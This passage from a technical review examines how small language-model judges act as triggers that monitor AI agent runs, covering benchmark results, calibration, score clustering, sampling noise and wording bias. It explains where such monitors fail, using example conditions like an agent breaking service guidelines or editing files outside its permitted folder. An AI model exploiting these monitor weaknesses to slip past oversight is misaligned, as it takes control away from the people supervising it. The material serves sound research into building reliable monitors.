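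Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, then tried triggers that respond to changes in the frustration score instead of its level. The best of them fired no more than three times per run, which ended the constant alarms, but the timing was still poor. On the labelled run, only two of the new triggers' nine firings fell on an action that at least two annotators had flagged, and Modgil attributes both to chance.

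### Questions with a checkable answer

Small judges are easier to assess when researchers know the correct answers in advance. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 318 customer-service conversations in which a simulated agent followed a set of guidelines, some of which the researchers had altered. They therefore knew which guideline governed each reply and which replies broke the original guidelines. The judge read the finished conversation and the original guidelines, then named the guideline that governed each reply and said whether the reply broke it. Some guidelines were conditional, such as transferring the customer at once if they ask for a human, but the published scores combine these with general rules and step-by-step procedures.

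The ranges below cover three industries. A compliant reply counts as correct only if the judge also named the right guideline.

| Judge | Compliant replies judged correctly | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43–54% | 22–37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37–42% | 31–44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56–65% | 41–58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51–57% | 15–27% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% |
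| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% |

Larger judges generally did better, but training mattered more than size. After training on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations, Qwen3-8B caught about three times as many violations as before, and more than GPT-5 did. It did nearly as well in healthcare and insurance, which it had not trained on, although the same software had generated the conversations in all three domains. A designer with a fixed set of conditions and enough labelled examples may therefore not need a large judge.

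The violations in this test were unusually hard to spot, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that another judge model had overlooked. That selection may also have let in some doubtful labels. In one example, a passenger reports a damaged wheelchair. Under the guideline, the agent should transfer the passenger to a human or to a claims workflow, but it starts taking the claim itself. The benchmark counts this as a violation. GPT-5 did not, and its judgement is at least arguable.

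GPT-5's most common mistake was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant replies and 70% of the missed violations. In one case the agent had transferred a caller to a human and was saying goodbye, but GPT-5 still applied the rule about transfers. A judge that checks one condition at a time, as in the detector puzzle, doesn't have to choose a guideline, but it can still confuse the condition with a similar one.

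*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model recognises, without being asked, that an earlier remark has become relevant. In a typical case, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, the conversation moves on, and the user later writes that they have arrived. A good reply reminds the user about the cello. The assistant has to recognise the need for a reminder while replying, with no separate judge to prompt it. GPT-4o graded the replies.

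| Model | Reminds when needed | Reminds when the user also asks for something else | Stays silent when no reminder is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 13% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 69% | 36% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

Model size again predicted performance poorly, since Gemma gave more of the needed reminders than a non-reasoning Qwen model almost nine times as large. Reasoning helped more than size, but GPT-5.2 also gave a reminder in 56% of the cases where the user had already dealt with the problem or the situation no longer called for one. A test with only cases that need a reminder would not have detected these unnecessary ones.

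Longer conversations made models worse at noticing when a reminder was needed, even when they could still recall the relevant fact. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations from about 2,500 tokens to 40,000, the share of needed reminders that GPT-4.1 gave fell from 73% to 51%, and GPT-5.2's share fell from 98% to 93%. In conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o could answer a direct question, such as where the cello was, at least 98% of the time, but its unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to under 40%.

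This is an argument for a separate judge, because a trigger's condition states what to look for. The benefit probably depends on how specific the condition is. Checking whether "the user is leaving the taxi and the cello is still in the trunk" is close to answering a direct question. If the condition is "the agent has overlooked something it learned earlier", the judge still has to find the relevant fact itself, much like the unprompted assistant.

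The experiment also hints at how to shorten the judge's input. With GPT-4.1, a system that retrieved earlier messages by their similarity to the latest one scored 52% overall, against 60% for the full conversation, because a message like "I've arrived" has little in common with one about a cello. A system that kept important facts always in context scored 62%. For a trigger, a running summary would therefore probably supplement the recent messages better than a similarity search.

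### Facts in the log and the need for help

A careful reader of the whole log can tell whether a rule once worked or whether the agent has finished a task. Judging whether the agent needs help is different, because it requires comparing what will happen if the system intervenes with what will happen if it does not. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) counts an intervention as needed only if it would make the agent more likely to complete the task than leaving it alone, which rules out cases where the agent is already correcting its own mistake. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels with access to how each run had continued, but it still had to guess what an intervention would have changed. A judge in a live trigger has to predict both outcomes, because the rest of the run has not happened yet.

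Some questions fall between these two kinds because they concern facts that take some interpretation. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on each step of finished runs in which agents operated a computer. The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest. Both used their highest reasoning setting and read the entire run at once, so they could see what happened after each step. The scores below are a form of F1, out of 100, measured against human labels.

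| Question about a step | Luna | Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.7 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does this step complete the subgoal? | 93.3 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does this step make progress? | 52.8 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal possible here? | 58.9 | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The small judge was about as good as the large one on the first two questions, and the full set of judgments cost $15 with Luna and $250 with Sol. It was far worse than the large one at judging progress, which many conditions that designers would like to use, such as "the agent is getting nowhere", depend on. Neither model was good at recognising an impossible subgoal. The models' own limitations seem to explain most of the weaker results on progress and feasibility, since trained annotators with written definitions agreed well on both (kappas of 0.869 and 0.847), although Wang and colleagues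 suggest that these questions are more subjective.

A small judge may do better if it only has to compare an answer with a reference. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that returns a probability without writing any text, on choosing the correct answer from two finished ones. It was right 66.6% of the time on its own, and 88.0% of the time when it only had to judge whether each answer agreed with a reference answer from GPT-5.6. The test used single answers rather than agent runs, and a live trigger seldom has a reference for what the agent should do next.

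Instead of asking whether the agent needs help, a designer can often ask whether the log meets a specific condition. For example, "the agent is stuck" could become "the agent has run the same failing test three times without changing the code in between". Two people are more likely to agree on whether that happened, so the designer can measure the judge's errors. The narrower condition will miss other ways of being stuck, and ordinary code could check it without a judge. A small judge is more useful for conditions that depend on what the text in the log means, such as "the agent's latest edit does not address the cause it identified earlier".

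## What the score means and how much it varies

When the judge in the detector puzzle returns a 6, the number could be a probability (the condition probably holds), a degree (it holds to a moderate extent) or a severity (the situation matters a fair amount).

These readings can give very different numbers for the same log. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to change files in only one folder, and the condition is "the agent has changed files outside its folder". The log shows 40 edits, and 39 of them are clearly inside the folder. The other changed a settings file, but the log doesn't show whether this was the agent's own copy or the one that controls the company's live website. A judge that rates probability would give about 5, because the chances are roughly even. A judge that rates degree might give 1, because at most one edit in 40 broke the rule. A judge that rates severity might give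 9, because a wrong edit could take the website down. With a threshold of 6, only the severity rating would set off the trigger.

The puzzle's prompt describes a 10 as "clearly met", which could mean either a probability or a degree. Probability is the easiest reading to check, because a designer can collect the cases that scored 6 and count how often the condition held. The designer can then account for severity by setting a lower threshold for conditions that are more harmful to miss.

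### Calibration and ranking

A reliability table groups checks by score and shows how often the condition held in each group. The table below adds invented scores to the earlier example of 100 checks. Each score is treated as a probability, so a 7 means 70%.

| Score | Checks | Condition held | Share | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 10 points |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 25 points |
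| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 40 points |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 40 points |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 40 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of checks in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of checks, n_b is the number in group b, conf(b) is the group's average score read as a probability, and acc(b) is the share of the group in which the condition held. For the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.22. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also subtracts accuracy from confidence to measure overconfidence. That also gives 0.22 here, because the average score is too high in every group.

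The judge in the table is poorly calibrated but ranks cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the condition holds scores higher than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A score can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. A judge that gave every check a 1 would be perfectly calibrated here, because the condition holds in 10% of checks, but it could not tell one check from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. A trigger needs good ranking above all, because labelled cases can be used afterwards to correct calibration but not ranking.

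### Ten points on the scale, few in use

Models tend to use only a few of the numbers a scale offers. The most relevant example is Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge in the detector puzzle. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 models graded essays from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. On the 15 essays that every judge and examiner graded, Haiku gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5. Across all 150 essays, it added a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s. Its written reasons were coherent, so it had engaged with the essays, but any threshold from 4 to 7 would have produced the same decisions on those 15.

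The official grading rules may partly explain this. They divide the scale into bands, including 1–2, 2–5, 5–6 and 7–8, and Haiku's four values are the midpoints of these bands. Haiku may have picked a band and taken the middle. A trigger prompt without bands could produce a different pattern.

Scores also cluster on familiar numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same finished answers on 13 different scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. On a deliberately odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Even changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 moved the score by more than a tenth of the scale for 5% of answers to maths problems and 20% of answers in an instruction-following test.

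Some small judges ranked answers fairly well even though most of their scores moved when the scale changed. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 88% of Gemma-3-4B's scores moved by more than a tenth of the scale, against 12.7% for GPT-5.4. Yet Gemma's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.875, not far below GPT-5.4's 0.934. Size doesn't fully explain the shift, since only 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's scores moved that much. A designer who changes the scale or the judge should therefore choose the threshold again, even if the new judge ranks cases equally well.

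Judges that grade answers usually bunch their scores near the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 70B gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the worse answer in each pair. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used judges on research-level mathematics. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the range, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, concentrated theirs near 10.

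A trigger's scores may cluster around different values, because these judges were rating answers that often looked good, while a trigger usually checks for something rare. Before choosing a threshold, a designer can plot the scores from real runs. If none fall between 4 and 7, thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 will all give the same results.

### Stated confidence in small and large models

In much of the research on calibration, a model rates how sure it is of its own answer. This differs from judging another agent's run, but it tests whether the confidence numbers a model writes help predict whether its answers are right.

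Small models' stated confidence scores carry very little information. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
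|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | Science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Misconceptions | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Misconceptions | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misconceptions | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Gemma3-12B | Science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. Gemma3-12B had a low expected calibration error (ECE), but its confidence was almost useless for picking out its wrong answers.

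Two other studies report similar overconfidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In the same study, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could partly separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.6 to 0.8) on questions where stated confidence performed close to chance. The activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from the stated confidence.

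Newer and larger models also differ from one another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on questions where the evidence was either in plain view or buried. These are the answers that the models rated 90 to 100 for confidence.

| Model | Evidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Plain | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
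| Fable 5 | Buried | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Buried | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Fable 5 was well calibrated when the evidence was plain and about 5 points overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 to 17 points overconfident in both cases, and almost all of its answers were in this top group. The accuracy behind a score of 9 out of 10 can therefore differ between two strong models, and within the same model when the evidence is harder to find.

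### The same text, different scores

Run-to-run variance is a separate problem from poor calibration. Girrbach and colleagues had each of 12 judge models rate every answer ten times at temperature 0.7, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. For the most consistent judges, which had 70 billion parameters, 70–80% of ratings matched the judge's most frequent score for that answer. For two small judges, Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, only 40–50% did.

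Simpler verdicts also vary from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on the same material. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of them, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases when it compared pairs of chatbot conversations and could choose the first, the second or a tie. On a yes/no question about whether a summary was faithful to its article, Qwen3-32B's agreement with itself was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, while Llama 3.1 70B's was only 0.33.

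Overall results can look steady despite these changes. Qwen3's accuracy on the yes/no question had a standard deviation of only 0.32 points between runs, because changes for the better and for the worse largely cancelled out.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured how much a judge's scores vary for single items and for averages. GPT-4o mini judged 200 items per task ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 1. For single items, the average standard deviation across the ten scores was between 0.043 and 0.054. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow mainly because each average covers so many items. Averaging over 200 items divides independent noise by the square root of 200, or about 14, so a standard deviation of 0.05 on single items gives a 95% interval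 about 0.014 wide.

Even the figure for single items can hide large changes. An average standard deviation of 0.05 could mean that every score moves slightly, or that nine items in ten never change while the tenth flips between 0 and 1 with equal odds. The benchmark's rankings would be much the same in both cases, but a trigger would behave very differently. Dalerci and colleagues do not report how many items flipped.

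### Why a trigger feels the noise

A trigger acts on a single score. Suppose a judge reads the same excerpt many times and returns 5 on 60% of calls and 6 on 40%. With a threshold of 6, the trigger fires 40% of the time, and two calls lead to different decisions 48% of the time.

Suppose a designer tests 200 excerpts like this one. The average score will be very close to 5.4 on every run, and about 80 excerpts will fire each time, but only about 32 of those 80 will fire again on the next run. The designer could not detect this problem from the average score or the total number of firings. A better test is to score each excerpt several times and count how many excerpts get scores on both sides of the threshold.

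Combining several calls changes how often the trigger fires, and the effect depends on how the designer combines them. The table assumes independent calls, a threshold of 6 and a judge that returns only 5s and 6s.

| Share of calls returning 6 | One call fires | Median of five fires | Mean of five fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 8% |
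| 80% | 80% | 94% | 33% |

The median reaches 6 if at least three of the five calls return 6, so it follows the majority. Using it makes the decision more consistent, but each added call helps only a little when the judge is nearly evenly split. The mean reaches 6 only if all five calls return 6, because a single 5 pulls it below the threshold. A trigger that uses the mean would therefore usually not fire, even where 80% of single calls would. With a threshold of 5.5, the mean and the median would agree in every row. A designer who replaces single scores with averages needs to choose the threshold again.

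### What temperature 0 leaves behind

At temperature 0, a model always returns its most likely output, so the judge in the example would give a 5 every time and the trigger would never fire on that excerpt. This removes a 40% chance of a false alarm if the condition doesn't hold, but it also removes a 40% chance of catching the condition if it does.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling noise but not bias, because a biased judge's most likely score is wrong. Haiku's clustering on two scores and the overconfidence that Shen measured both occurred at temperature 0.

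Scores can also vary between calls at temperature 0. Dalerci and colleagues used that setting with a fixed random seed, and GPT-4o mini's scores still changed. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that averaging eight calls at temperature 0 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which could not happen if all eight were identical. They suspect that small rounding differences in the hardware cause the variation.

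Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling (temperature 0) makes judges less accurate, but their figures are weak evidence for this. Accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of an average single run, no more than the standard deviation between runs. A stronger reason not to rely on temperature 0 is that it hides how close a decision was. A designer who runs the judge repeatedly at temperature 1 can see that its verdicts on an excerpt split 60 to 40.

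### Repeated calls

Averaging repeated calls produced the largest gains in Lail and Markham's study. Their judges rated each of four answers to a question on a scale of 1 to 10, and a judge was correct only if it scored the best answer higher than the other three. The cost column compares eight calls per answer with a single call to GPT-5.4.

| Judge | One call | Mean of three | Mean of eight | Cost of eight |
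|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | 0.4× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 1.3× |

Small judges gained the most from repeated calls, and three calls provided about 70% of the benefit of eight. Eight calls to Haiku were more accurate than eight to GPT-5.4 and cost about a quarter as much.

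Averaging should help a trigger less than it helped in this test. The test counted every tie as an error, but a trigger compares one score with a fixed threshold, so it has no ties to break. For GPT-5.4, averaging cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If these were all ties for first place, the whole improvement came from breaking ties, and outright wrong choices rose from about 8% to 14%.

The yes/no question in *Rating Roulette* is closer to a trigger's decision. On that question, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Averaging can make scores much more consistent without making them much more accurate. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. On a reliability measure where 1 means that repeated scores agree perfectly, single scores reached 0.748 and five-call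 averages reached 0.937. But if a judge tends to give an 8 when the condition doesn't hold, averaging makes it raise that false alarm more consistently.

The cost of repeated scoring depends on how the designer makes the calls. Some providers can return several answers to one request and charge for the input only once, as in Lail and Markham's study. This suits a judge that reads a long excerpt and writes a single number. With separate calls, the designer pays the full cost each time. In the detector puzzle, where the judge already added substantially to the cost of a run, calling it five times per check could more than double the total. A cheaper option is to repeat only checks whose first score is near the threshold, since other scores are less likely to cross it when repeated.

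Lail and Markham also tried using disagreement between calls to decide when to consult a larger model. Disagreement was only a weak sign of error (AUROC 0.60). The best low-budget version reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight calls to the small model were more accurate and cost less.

### Token probabilities and reference examples

A single call can also give an average if the provider returns the probability the judge assigned to each possible score before writing one. This average, called the expected score, is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. In the earlier example, it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4.

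The expected score keeps information that the most likely score loses. Suppose one judge gives a 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 6, while another gives 90% to 5 and 10% to 6. The most likely score is 5 for both, but their expected scores are 5.4 and 5.1. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves the general point, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats the written score as a coarse summary of the judge's distribution over scores.

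Girrbach and colleagues found that expected scores helped when a judge had to score the better of two answers higher, raising average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. Expected scores made almost no difference when the judge had to match the reference rating of a single answer, which is closer to what a trigger does. Phi-4's correlation with the reference ratings stayed at 0.59, and Llama's went from 0.61 to 0.60.

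The method can also fail. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on pairs fell from 74% to 64%, and Prometheus did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number. The probabilities can be poorly calibrated too. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Gemma-3-4B had an ECE of 0.497 using token probabilities, which was better than the 0.783 for its stated confidence but still very poor.

Expected scores need no extra calls, but they require token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. In the form that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the judge must also give its number without reasoning in writing first. This may hurt its performance, since written reasoning helped the judge in Parlant's tests.

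Another remedy is to put an example with its score into the prompt, to show the judge how to use the scale. In Lail and Markham's study, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with one call from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. A poor answer worked slightly better as the example than a good one, and an example from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category. With eight calls, examples did not reliably improve accuracy, and they raised the cost from 5.0 to 5.6 times the baseline. Adding one sentence about what to look for in each category helped more, raising accuracy by 3 points with one call and 2 points with eight, at little extra cost.

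These examples came from short questions and answers. A scored excerpt from an agent's run would be longer. It might help more if it showed a case close to the threshold, but the study did not test this.

### Recalibration on labelled cases

Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency that labelled cases show. For the judge in the reliability table, a 7 becomes 30% and a 9 becomes 50%. When the scores take many different values, a designer can fit a smooth curve instead. Shen used a standard method called Platt scaling:

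new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here c is the stated confidence, logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), σ is the inverse of the logit, and a and b are numbers fitted to the labelled cases. Fitting a and b to 200 labelled questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on the misconception questions from 0.211 to 0.030. Gemma3-1B's ECE on the science questions fell from 0.687 to 0.030.

Gemma3-1B still couldn't pick out its correct answers. Shen proves that recalibration can't fix this if it keeps the scores in the same order. Every threshold on the new scale selects the same cases as some threshold on the old one, so the available trade-offs between false alarms and misses stay the same. Recalibration does make it easier to choose a threshold, because the designer knows what each one means.

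The corrections also don't carry over well to other tasks. Shen used the science questions to choose thresholds meant to keep errors among accepted answers below 20%, then applied those thresholds to the misconception questions. Without recalibration, all five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A designer with four triggers should therefore expect to label cases for each one, and again after changing the judge.

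When a condition is rare, it takes many checks to collect enough high scores to measure how often they are right. In the reliability table, the condition held in five of the ten checks that scored 9, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The cases should also come from many different runs, because successive checks of one run share most of their text and so provide less information than checks of separate runs.

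A smaller labelled set can be enough to correct an overall rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many judge labels to estimate how often a model fails. The underlying idea also works for the invented trigger, which fires in 80% of checks where the condition holds, 13.3% of checks where it doesn't, and 20% of checks overall. The condition therefore holds in (20 − 13.3) / (80 − 13.3), or 10%, of checks, which matches the table. A designer can use this to estimate how often a condition arises across thousands of runs, but not to tell which firings were false alarms.

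## How wording, the judge model and the agent's own words bias the score

Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation in a score, but not a bias that all the calls share. The wording of the condition, the choice of judge model and the agent's description of its own work can all cause such a bias.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models on ten questions, using two prompts that asked for the same thing. Each judge chose the better of two answers to each question 20 times per prompt. The answer chosen most often differed between the prompts on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these differences may have causes other than wording, because the majority of 20 calls can change by chance when a judge is almost evenly split, and one of the prompts also gave step-by-step instructions.

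### One condition in four wordings

The table shows four illustrative rewrites of the rule-change condition from the detector puzzle. The last column contains guesses, not measurements.

| Wording | Condition | How a judge might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A rule that used to work has stopped working | Looks for earlier successes and a later failure |
| Leading | The agent's recent failures suggest that the rule has changed | Treats any failure as a sign of change and scores too high |
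| Two questions in one | The rule has stopped working and the agent is confused | Gives 0, 5 or 10 if the rule has changed but the agent is not confused |
| Negated | The rule that used to work is not still working | Overlooks the "not" and reverses the scale |

Reversals can also occur in careful work. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports one in an earlier version of its own benchmark. One wording of a yes/no question swapped the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

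Wording can also bias the outcome when a system compares scores across conditions, as the one in the detector puzzle does. If the wording of the randomness condition happens to add two points to its score, the agent may receive the wrong explanation of its observations, even though the judge interpreted the log correctly.

### What rewording changes

The current version of JudgeSense tests 25 judges on 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. Each judge sees each item under two wordings of the same instruction. In one pair, the first wording asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate". Judges can also disagree with themselves, so the researchers send each wording twice and calculate:

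cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

If a trigger fires with probability p under one wording and q under the other, changing the wording between two calls lowers their average rate of agreement by (p − q)². Suppose the trigger fires on 90% of calls under the first wording and 50% under the second. Two calls with the same wording then lead to the same decision 66% of the time on average, and two calls with different wordings do so 50% of the time. The difference is 16 percentage points, or 0.4².

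The table shows the average cost for each task and the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge in the detector puzzle. The averages exclude judges whose answers were consistent on less than 90% of repeats.

| Task | Possible answers | Average cost | Haiku, same wording | Haiku, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 points | 100% | 95.6% |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points | 99.0% | 93.0% |
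| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| How coherent is this summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | 99.8% | 79.2% |

Haiku gave almost every summary the same rating when given the same prompt twice, but changed about one rating in five when the prompt was reworded. A designer who tested only by repeating the prompt would have thought these ratings very reliable.

The first and last tasks are the most relevant to a trigger, because in both, the judge considers one item at a time. The evidence for them is also the strongest. Several of the 25 judges came from the same companies. After Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, only the losses on these two tasks were clearly above 2 points, the minimum they had set for practical interest.

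A trigger would be less sensitive than the coherence figure suggests, because a threshold turns the rating into a yes-or-no decision. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the average loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. For a judge that always gives the same rating to the same input, this means about seven changed decisions in a hundred. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point on the rating scale, so the excerpts at risk are those that score close to the threshold.

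JudgeSense also doesn't show whether a new wording raises or lowers scores, so it can't show which kinds of wording cause false alarms. If a new wording raises half of the affected scores and lowers the other half, the trigger fires as often as before, but on different excerpts. Coherence is also unusually vague to rate. The best of the 25 judges matched the human rating on 45% of summaries, while a judge that always answered 4 would have matched 35%. Scores for a condition about a specific event may depend less on its wording. Nobody checked independently that each pair of instructions asks for the same judgement, so some of the changes in score may reflect differences in meaning.

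Larger judges were not reliably less sensitive. Llama 3 8B lost the most on coherence, at 33 points, but among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, sensitivity did not fall steadily with size on any of the four tasks.

### Instructions for unclear cases

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on material closer to an agent's run. The judges rated an agent's planned tool calls at 0, 0.5 or 1 on four measures, such as whether the calls were in the right order, and the researchers compared these ratings with a program's scores. Changing the temperature of Qwen3-32B between 0.3 and 1.0 moved its agreement with the program by at most 0.6 points. That figure is an average over almost 3,800 tasks, so many individual ratings may still have changed.

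Verma and colleagues also say that minor wording changes can move agreement by 1 to 5 points, but their experiment changed the judge's default score rather than just paraphrasing the prompt. One prompt told the judge to give full marks unless it found a clear fault, and the other made 0.5 the default. On the hardest tasks, the lower default raised agreement on tool calls by 0.4 to 1.0 points for the three strongest agents, and by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. Judges had scored the weak agents too high when full marks were the default.

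A trigger's prompt needs a similar instruction for unclear cases. "Give 0 unless the log clearly shows the event" should lead to fewer false alarms and more misses than a prompt with no such instruction. The detector puzzle's prompt defined only the two ends of the scale, which left the scoring of unclear cases to each judge model.

### Why a more consistent judge can depend more on wording

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated the effect of wording from random variation in judges that compared two answers. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings. For each wording, it judged every pair four times in each order. The researchers estimated the wording effect by measuring how far the verdicts under each wording were from the average over all wordings, using squared distances. Lowering the temperature from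 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35.4% to 0.6%, but raised the estimated wording effect nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

A simple model in the paper explains how both can happen. Suppose a judge hesitates between 5 and 6 for an excerpt, and the threshold is 6. Wording A makes a 6 slightly more likely, and wording B makes a 5 slightly more likely by the same amount. If a is the strength of these preferences and T is the temperature, then:

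wording effect = ½ tanh²(a / 2T)

disagreement between identical calls = 1 / (2 cosh²(a / 2T))

With a = 0.5, the trigger behaves as follows.

| Temperature | Fires under A | Fires under B | Identical calls disagree | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 47% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 14% | 0.36 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The last two columns always add up to one half. The judge's preferences are the same at every temperature, but at a high temperature random choices mostly hide them, and at temperature 0 even a slight preference decides every call.

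If the same score is slightly more likely under both wordings, lowering the temperature makes the two wordings more likely to get the same score. This must have happened often with Qwen, because agreement between calls with different wordings rose from 57% to 71%. A low temperature can therefore make a judge more consistent, but the remaining disagreement is mostly bias, and repeating the same prompt at that temperature won't reveal it.

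The usual way of estimating the wording effect missed the rise. With only a few calls per wording, two wordings can produce different verdicts by luck, and a simple estimate counts this as an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues calculate the excess as:

excess = (K − 1) / (2KR) × disagreement between identical calls

Here K is the number of wordings and R is the number of calls for each wording and order. With 48 wordings and four calls, the excess was 0.043 at temperature 1 and less than 0.001 at temperature 0. Adding the excess to the corrected estimate gives 0.055 at both temperatures, so the simple estimate appeared not to change with temperature.

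The wording effect also rose for Gemma4-31B, but by only 0.014. Further tests on new items and new wordings found similar or smaller increases for both models. These tests compared two answers, and verdicts in such comparisons also depend on which answer comes first. The explanation should also apply to ratings, because it requires only that the judge be uncertain between two outputs, but the size of the effect may differ.

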